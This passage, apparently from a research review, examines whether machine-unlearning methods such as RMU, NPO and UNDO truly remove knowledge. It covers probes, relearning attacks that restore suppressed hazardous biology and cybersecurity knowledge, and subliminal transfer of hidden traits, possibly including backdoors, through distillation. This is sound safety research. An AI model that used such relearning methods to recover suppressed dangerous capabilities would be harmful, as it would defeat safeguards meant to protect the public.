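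He compared each model with the retrained one using a score that is 0.5 when a test cannot distinguish them and 1 when it separates them perfectly. When the test used the models' answers, those with frozen layers scored 0.52 to 0.55, which made them almost indistinguishable from the retrained model. When it used probes at the last layer, they scored 0.81 to 0.89, so probes can detect this kind of hiding.

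To test relearning, Kaleem trained each model on facts about half of the forgotten people and tested it on the other half. This avoids the flaw in the pruning experiment, because one invented person's birth city gives no clue to another's. If a model improves more on the second half than a control does, the extra improvement has to come from something already in the model.

He then applied both tests to two methods made for language models. NPO is a restrained form of gradient ascent, and RMU pushes hidden activations on the forget set towards a random direction. In Qwen3 with RMU, the probe identified 10% of the cities, the same as in the retrained model. But relearning gave a score of 0.82, and the RMU model improved more on the untaught half than the original model did. The information was still there in a form that a linear probe cannot detect. So although a high probe score is good evidence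 that information is only hidden, a low score is weak evidence that it has been removed.

The relearning result for NPO is less certain. Its scores in Qwen3 were 0.58 to 0.61, and with only 48 people, chance alone would typically move such a score by about 0.06. Kaleem ran the test on only one retrained model, so there is no measure of how much retrained models differ.

The test that took the least compute distinguished every unlearned model from the retrained one. Nothing in the retrained model's training would make it rank a person's true city below the others, but the unlearned models gave that city far too little probability. With RMU in Qwen3, the true city was about 3,000 times less likely than in the retrained model, and with NPO the gap was much larger. NPO also lowered the probabilities for people whom no model had learned about, so some of this was general damage, and the rest was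 the Streisand effect again.

### Relearning with unrelated data

The strongest evidence that knowledge is only hidden comes from models that regain it after training on data that doesn't teach it. Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, used NPO to suppress a model's knowledge of cyberattacks, then trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia text. The model quickly began to regain the suppressed knowledge. General articles are unlikely to have taught it the answers to WMDP's cybersecurity questions, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the network.

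Hatami and colleagues may have found another case. They made a network forget the CIFAR-10 classes one after another by random relabelling. After the second round it recognised no cars, but its average accuracy on cars and aeroplanes was 44.5%, so its accuracy on aeroplanes, the class it had forgotten in the first round, must have been about 89%. If the second round started from the first round's network and used no correctly labelled aeroplanes, the network regained the ability to recognise them without being retrained to do so.

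### Measuring the whole relearning curve

Relearn time measures only when a network crosses a threshold, and it can conflict with the result of a probe. In Tarun and colleagues' test, a network unlearned with UNSIR took longer than the retrained model to relearn aeroplanes. But Gao and colleagues found that the features of an UNSIR network separated a removed class better than the retrained model's did.

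Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, add up the error over the whole of relearning:

$$\text{RCD} = \sum_{t=0}^{K}\big[\Phi(\theta_t, D_f) - \Phi(\theta^*, D_f)\big]$$

*Φ* is the error or loss on the forget set, *θ_t* is the network after *t* steps of relearning, and *θ\** is the best network that this training can reach. Suppose one network has errors of 80, 20, 10 and 0 over four steps, and another has errors of 80, 70, 60 and 0. Both recover at the fourth step, so their relearn times are equal. But the first has a delay of 110 and the second has a delay of 210, because the first recovers most of the ability almost at once.

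Fine-tuning and SCRUB had short delays on Tiny ImageNet with a random part of the data removed. The methods ranked much the same at learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.0001.

Tran and Woo treat a longer delay as always better, so a method can score well by overshooting, as it can with ZRF. The sum includes the error before relearning begins, so being confidently wrong about the forget set raises a network's score. General damage to the network can raise it too. SalUn, a form of relabelling that changes only selected weights, had one of the longer delays, but its retained accuracy was 57%, compared with 93% for the retrained model. A delay close to the retrained model's would be a better target for privacy.

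The score also depends on the training procedure, and an attacker would use whichever optimiser works fastest. The paper's own unlearning method raises the loss on the forget set and mixes random noise into the weights to lengthen the delay. The method lengthened the delay in image classifiers under plain gradient descent. In an image generator that relearned with Adam, a common optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, adding both components shortened the delay, from 538 to 517 with one base method and from 530 to 507 with another.

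### Different solutions with similar outputs

Cheng and Amiri compared unlearned and retrained models through their weights. They moved in a straight line from one model to the other and tested the models along the way:

$$\theta(t) = (1-t)\,\theta_{\text{retrained}} + t\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

If performance changes smoothly along the line, the two models are linearly connected. Earlier work on ordinary training found that linearly connected networks tend to rely on similar internal features. A sudden jump in the middle suggests that the two models work differently, even if their scores match.

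On TOFU, the benchmark about invented authors, most unlearning methods were not smoothly connected to the retrained model on measures of forgetting, though general performance usually stayed stable along the line between the two models. Cheng and Amiri conclude that approximate methods mostly produce acceptable outputs through a different mechanism from retraining. That fits an experiment by Lee, Foote and colleagues, in which a model trained to copy a perfect reference still relearned the removed skill quickly.

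A jump along the line between two models' weights doesn't by itself show that old information remains. Networks trained from scratch can differ only in the order of their neurons, and mixing their weights then produces a network that works badly. This is less of a worry on TOFU, where both models start from the same pretrained weights. Running the same test between two models retrained with different random seeds would show how much of the jump is ordinary variation, but the main results don't include this comparison.

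They also tested models along the line from the original model to the unlearned one. On a benchmark of books and news articles, the models stopped reproducing passages word for word before they began to fail questions about the content. Unlearning that stops early may therefore prevent a model from reciting a text without removing its knowledge of what the text says.

Cheng and Amiri ran a related test of the incompetent teacher on a dataset of drug interactions described in medical text. They unlearned the same model twice with different random seeds and connected the two resulting models by a smooth curve. Models along the curve had nearly the same forget accuracy but substantially different retained accuracy.

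NPO was the only method they found to be mechanistically similar to retraining. But its forgetting wore off after training on Wikipedia, and in Kaleem's tests it left the true answers far less probable than retraining did.

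## Does distilling into a fresh network make the removal last?

In every distillation method described so far, the student starts from the original model's weights. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, by Lee and colleagues, tests whether this matters by giving the student the best possible teacher, the retrained model.

The experiments used two small language models based on the design of Google's Gemma 2. The model meant to lose Korean and keep English had 100 million weights and was trained on about two billion tokens. The model meant to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction had 300 million weights and was trained on arithmetic and English text together. The experiments also included a retrained model for each task.

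Two students then learned to match the retrained model's output probabilities on all the data, including the Korean text and the multiplication problems. One started from the original model and the other from random weights. Distillation ran for a full pass through the training text, far longer than a typical unlearning run, and the divergence from the teacher fell almost to zero.

Finally, they tried to restore the missing skill by training both students and the teacher on the forget set for 500 steps. They repeated the attack at ten learning rates and used the attacker's best result at each point. The student that started from the original model relearned Korean and multiplication much faster than the teacher, while the student that started from random weights relearned them at about the teacher's speed.

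### Same outputs, different weights

A network with two weights shows how this can happen. Suppose it multiplies its input by *a* and then by *b*. One copy has *a* = 0 and *b* = 2, and another has *a* = 0 and *b* = 0.2, so both output zero for every input. An attacker then trains each copy to output 1 when the input is 1, using half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.1. After one step, *a* is 0.2 in the first copy and 0.02 in the second, and the outputs are 0.4 and 0.004. The first copy's output changes a hundred times as much because it still has a large *b* from earlier training. Before the attack, a loss that compares only outputs is the same for both copies.

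A better teacher cannot solve this problem for distillation methods that keep the original weights, since the teacher in this experiment was already the retrained model. Impair-and-repair methods also start from the original weights. Whether they avoid the problem depends on how much of the network the impair step destroys.

Image classifiers have the same weakness. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) made a ResNet18 forget a set of unusual aeroplane pictures from CIFAR-10. After unlearning, accuracy on those pictures was around 50%, the same as for the retrained model. They then fine-tuned on the retain set alone. With many of the methods, accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose to nearly 100%, while the retrained model stayed at 50%. The methods they tested included SCRUB, random relabelling, and dampening followed by fine-tuning. With typical pictures,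 the unlearned networks and the retrained one behaved alike.

Siddiqui and colleagues found that the networks most resistant to relearning had weights that had moved furthest from the original's. But distance alone is a crude guide, because random noise also moves the weights a long way. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) compared distance with a score for whether the changes fall on weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set. Across 30 unlearned language models, the score had a rank correlation of −0.78 with how much forgotten text came back after relearning, compared with −0.36 for distance. The score is very low for methods that change all the weights a little, and it ranks those methods poorly against each other.

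### Unlearn first, then distil

A developer who wants to unlearn something does not normally have a retrained model to copy. Lee and colleagues therefore replaced it with an ordinary unlearned model, in two steps:

1. Apply a standard unlearning method to the original model, so that it stops showing the unwanted skill.
2. Train a randomly initialised network of the same size to match that model's output probabilities on the original training data, without labels.

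The new student network learns only from its teacher's outputs, so any knowledge of Korean that remains in the teacher's weights but doesn't affect those outputs cannot reach the student this way.

They tried three methods for the first step: gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set; entropy maximisation, which trains the model to give every output equal probability on the forget set, as an ideal incompetent teacher would; and RMU. With every method and on both tasks, the distilled student relearned more slowly than its teacher. Some students were nearly as slow as the retrained model.

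Entropy maximisation almost completely suppressed the model's Korean. The Korean loss rose from 3.47 to 12.38, close to the score of about 12.45 that a model would get by guessing evenly among the roughly 256,000 tokens in Gemma's vocabulary. The English loss rose only from 4.94 to 4.99.

For arithmetic, RMU produced a worse teacher than entropy maximisation. The original model solved about 87% of both the retained and the forgotten problems. After RMU it solved 62% of the retained problems and 6.8% of the forgotten ones, compared with 80% and 1.3% after entropy maximisation. The student distilled from the RMU model also relearned faster than the others. Because RMU both damaged addition more and left more multiplication ability, the comparison can't show which of the two caused the faster relearning.

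The remaining multiplication is suspect because distillation passes on all of the teacher's probabilities, including those for the answers it ranks second and third. If the teacher must forget that a woman received treatment in Lyon, it may still favour Lyon after harmless text such as "She spent the summer in", and the student would learn this preference. Ordinary training on the same sentence would teach only the word that came next. The suppression therefore has to hold on all the text used for distillation, which a benchmark of direct questions cannot test.

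The method's main advantage is that it needs few labels. To train a model without the forget set, developers must first classify the whole training corpus. Lee and colleagues needed labels for less than 0.01% of it, because only the first step uses them. For Korean, they ran entropy maximisation for 100 training steps on batches of four passages. Developers often distil large models into cheaper ones anyway, and for them the method would add little more than the first step.

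### Mixing the old weights with noise

For everyone else, training a new network from random weights costs about as much as retraining. Lee and colleagues propose a compromise called UNDO, for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs. It damages the unlearned model instead of discarding it, then repairs the damage by distilling from the undamaged copy. The starting weights for the student are

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

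where *θ*_suppressed is the unlearned model's weights and *N* is a set of random weights of the kind that normally starts a training run. The setting *α* runs from 0 to 1 and controls how much of the old network goes, while *β* controls the size of the noise.

With *α* = 0, the student is identical to its teacher, so the result is ordinary unlearning. With *α* = 1 and *β* = 1, the student keeps none of the old weights, and UNDO becomes the two-step method above. With *α* = 0.5, UNDO halves every weight and adds some noise. Most of the experiments set *β* to 0.1, which makes that noise only 5% of the size of normal starting weights, so the damage comes mostly from shrinking the weights.

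Shrinking a transformer's weights is enough to disrupt it. An attention score is a product of the outputs of two sets of weights, so halving both sets cuts the score to a quarter.

The two-weight network suggests why the effect can persist after the repair. With *α* = 0.5 and no noise, the leftover *b* falls from 2 to 1. The output is still zero, so distillation leaves *b* at 1, and the first step of relearning now brings the output to 0.1 instead of 0.4. But if the outputs on retained inputs also depended on *b*, distillation would push it back up. If this is right, UNDO should work best on skills that share few weights with the rest of the network.

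The experiments measured resistance on a scale where 0 is the unlearned model and 1 is the retrained model. Distillation stopped once the student reached 95% of its teacher's retained performance, or after one pass through the training data. Higher values of *α* gave more resistance but needed more distillation. For Korean, the relationship was roughly linear, with a visible benefit starting at *α* = 0.2. For multiplication, resistance improved meaningfully only once *α* reached about 0.55. Changing *β* made much less difference.

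At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the retrained model's resistance with 60 to 80% of the compute, measured in training steps. A distillation step takes more computation than an ordinary one because the teacher also has to process the text, which adds about a third if the teacher is as large as the student. At equal batch sizes, 60 to 80% of the steps would therefore take about 80 to 107% of the computation. The arithmetic runs used equal batch sizes, but the language runs used smaller batches for distillation, which would lower the figure. The saving in labels is therefore more certain than the saving in compute.

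UNDO also resisted relearning better than rival methods when tested after 500 steps. Two of those methods were designed to resist relearning. Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for weights where small changes have little effect, and RepNoise adds noise to the internal representation of the forget set. Another, UNDIAL, uses distillation without first damaging the network.

### Hazardous knowledge in a larger model

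The test on WMDP, the benchmark of hazardous knowledge, was closer to real use and went less well. Lee and colleagues started from Gemma-2-2B, a public model with about two billion weights, and suppressed its knowledge of biology or cybersecurity with entropy maximisation or RMU. They then applied UNDO with *α* = 0.25 and *β* = 0, so the student's starting weights were the teacher's multiplied by 0.75, with no noise added.

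UNDO made the suppressed knowledge harder to recover for every combination of topic and initial unlearning method. The attacks varied the training data, passage length and learning rate, and some shrank the model's weights slightly before relearning. Lee and colleagues ran every attack on UNDO but only the most promising ones on the other methods, so the comparison, if anything, favours the other methods.

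UNDO lowered MMLU by 4.88 points on average. With that loss taken into account, it balanced resistance and general knowledge about as well as the other robust methods did, whereas it was clearly ahead of them on Korean and multiplication.

A stronger setting was not practical because it lowered MMLU accuracy too much. The original model scored 55%. After distillation, the score was 49% with *α* = 0.25, 37% with *α* = 0.35, and 25%, which is chance level, with *α* = 0.6, the value used in the comparison on Korean and multiplication.

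Lee and colleagues blame the small amount of repair. They distilled on 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the two trillion that Gemma-2-2B was trained on, and did not have access to the original text. On the small models, *α* = 0.6 required about 35% of the training corpus for language and 20% for arithmetic. If the same shares applied to Gemma-2-2B, repair would take 400 to 700 billion tokens, over a thousand times what they used. A large developer could train on that many, but it is untested whether doing so would restore the lost knowledge without also restoring the hazardous part.

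### How far the evidence goes

The clearest results come from very weak models. An English loss of 4.94 means that the 100-million-weight model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 0.7%. The skills were also unusually easy to separate, since Korean uses a different alphabet from English and multiplication problems are usually obvious. Dangerous biology shares its vocabulary and much of its reasoning with ordinary biology, so the teacher is more likely to leak it and distillation is more likely to restore the weights that support it.

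Lee and colleagues also knew exactly what they wanted to remove, because they had assembled the training data themselves. A developer who overlooks part of a skill in the first step will distil that part into the new network.

The 95% stopping rule compares the student with the teacher rather than the original model, so the total loss in retained accuracy can exceed 5%. In arithmetic, entropy maximisation had already lowered retained accuracy from 87.5% to 79.5%. A student at 95% of the teacher's level would solve about 75.5% of the retained problems, 12 points below the original model.

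These experiments used only relearning attacks, which are a demanding test, and the search over learning rates makes them stronger. But Kaleem found in tests on invented people that probes and relearning can give conflicting results, and nobody probed these students for hidden Korean. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, add that relearning speed also depends on how a network's weights are scaled, so slow relearning does not by itself prove removal. This matters here because the method works largely by shrinking weights.

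No independent group appears to have repeated the UNDO experiments. The closest work is by Tran and Woo, whose method also mixes trained weights with random starting weights. They report long relearning delays, whether the forget set was a random part of the data or whole classes.

Other work supports the premise that models regain suppressed knowledge much faster than they learn it for the first time. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), two of whom also worked on UNDO, tried to keep biology out of a 254-million-weight model trained on Wikipedia. After RMU, the model needed 13 million tokens of biology text to match the ordinary model's performance. Models trained without the biology articles needed 85 to 92 million.

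The paper's own method also needed 92 million. It reserves some neurons and attention heads for biology during training, then sets them to zero. This slowed training on general knowledge by 6%, but the method worked better than filtering when some biology text was mislabeled. It has to be in place before training starts, while UNDO can start from a finished model.

### Could hidden traits pass through anyway?

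Distillation into a fresh network removes a skill only if the teacher's outputs don't carry it. Subliminal learning, an effect Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, casts some doubt on whether that condition holds. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the set-up. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and have it continue sequences of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers, and fine-tune a student on the rest. In some cases, the student then says "cat" far more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

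The original explanation depends on the student and teacher starting from the same weights. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small amount *Δ*. On any input, their outputs then differ by about *JΔ*, where *J* records how each output responds to each weight. One training step of size *η* on the squared difference moves the student's weights by *ηJ*ᵀ*JΔ*, and the overlap of that movement with *Δ* is

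$$\Delta \cdot (\eta J^{\top} J \Delta) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \geq 0$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. It may take on traits of the teacher that are unrelated to the training text.

This matters for UNDO, whose student is a damaged copy of its teacher. The formula for the perturbed weights gives *Δ* = *α*(*θ*_suppressed − *βN*), which points mostly back towards the suppressed model. When *α* is small, distillation should tend to move the student back towards the weights that held the hidden skill. It only moves weights that affect the outputs, so a truly dormant weight, like *b* in the two-weight network, would stay shrunken. When *α* is large, the two networks are too far apart for the small-difference argument to apply.

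The finding that resistance grows with *α* is equally consistent with this account and with the simpler explanation that more damage leaves less of the old skill behind. To separate the two, one could repair the same damaged network with a different teacher that has similar outputs but started from other weights.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that subliminal learning doesn't require shared starting weights, so a student with fully random starting weights may not be safe. Using language models with 160 million weights, they fine-tuned students on number sequences from teachers with a favourite animal and compared them with control students trained on numbers from a model with no such preference.

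| What teacher and student share | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| The same trained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not the order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

The effect is usually tiny when teacher and student don't share starting weights, though it reached 61 points in one such run. Tang and colleagues also found transfer between different models when the student copied the teacher's probabilities, as it does in UNDO. In a version of that test where teacher and student were the same model, removing animal words from the loss cut the transfer sharply but not to zero, so much of the effect came from those words' probabilities. That part is ordinary leakage from a poorly suppressed teacher, and better suppression could reduce it.

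Nief and colleagues doubt that the effect matters much outside particular settings. In their experiments it appeared only with LoRA, which trains a small add-on instead of the model's own weights. It did not appear when they trained all the weights, as UNDO does, and it usually faded when they changed the instructions at the start of the conversation. However, Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they trained all the weights of a smaller model.

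For Korean and multiplication, the relearning tests already account for anything transferred this way, because they measure the finished student. Students that started from random weights and had a well-suppressed teacher showed little extra transfer in those tests. The tests did not measure other traits that the teacher might pass on, such as a bias or a backdoor that nobody tried to suppress.
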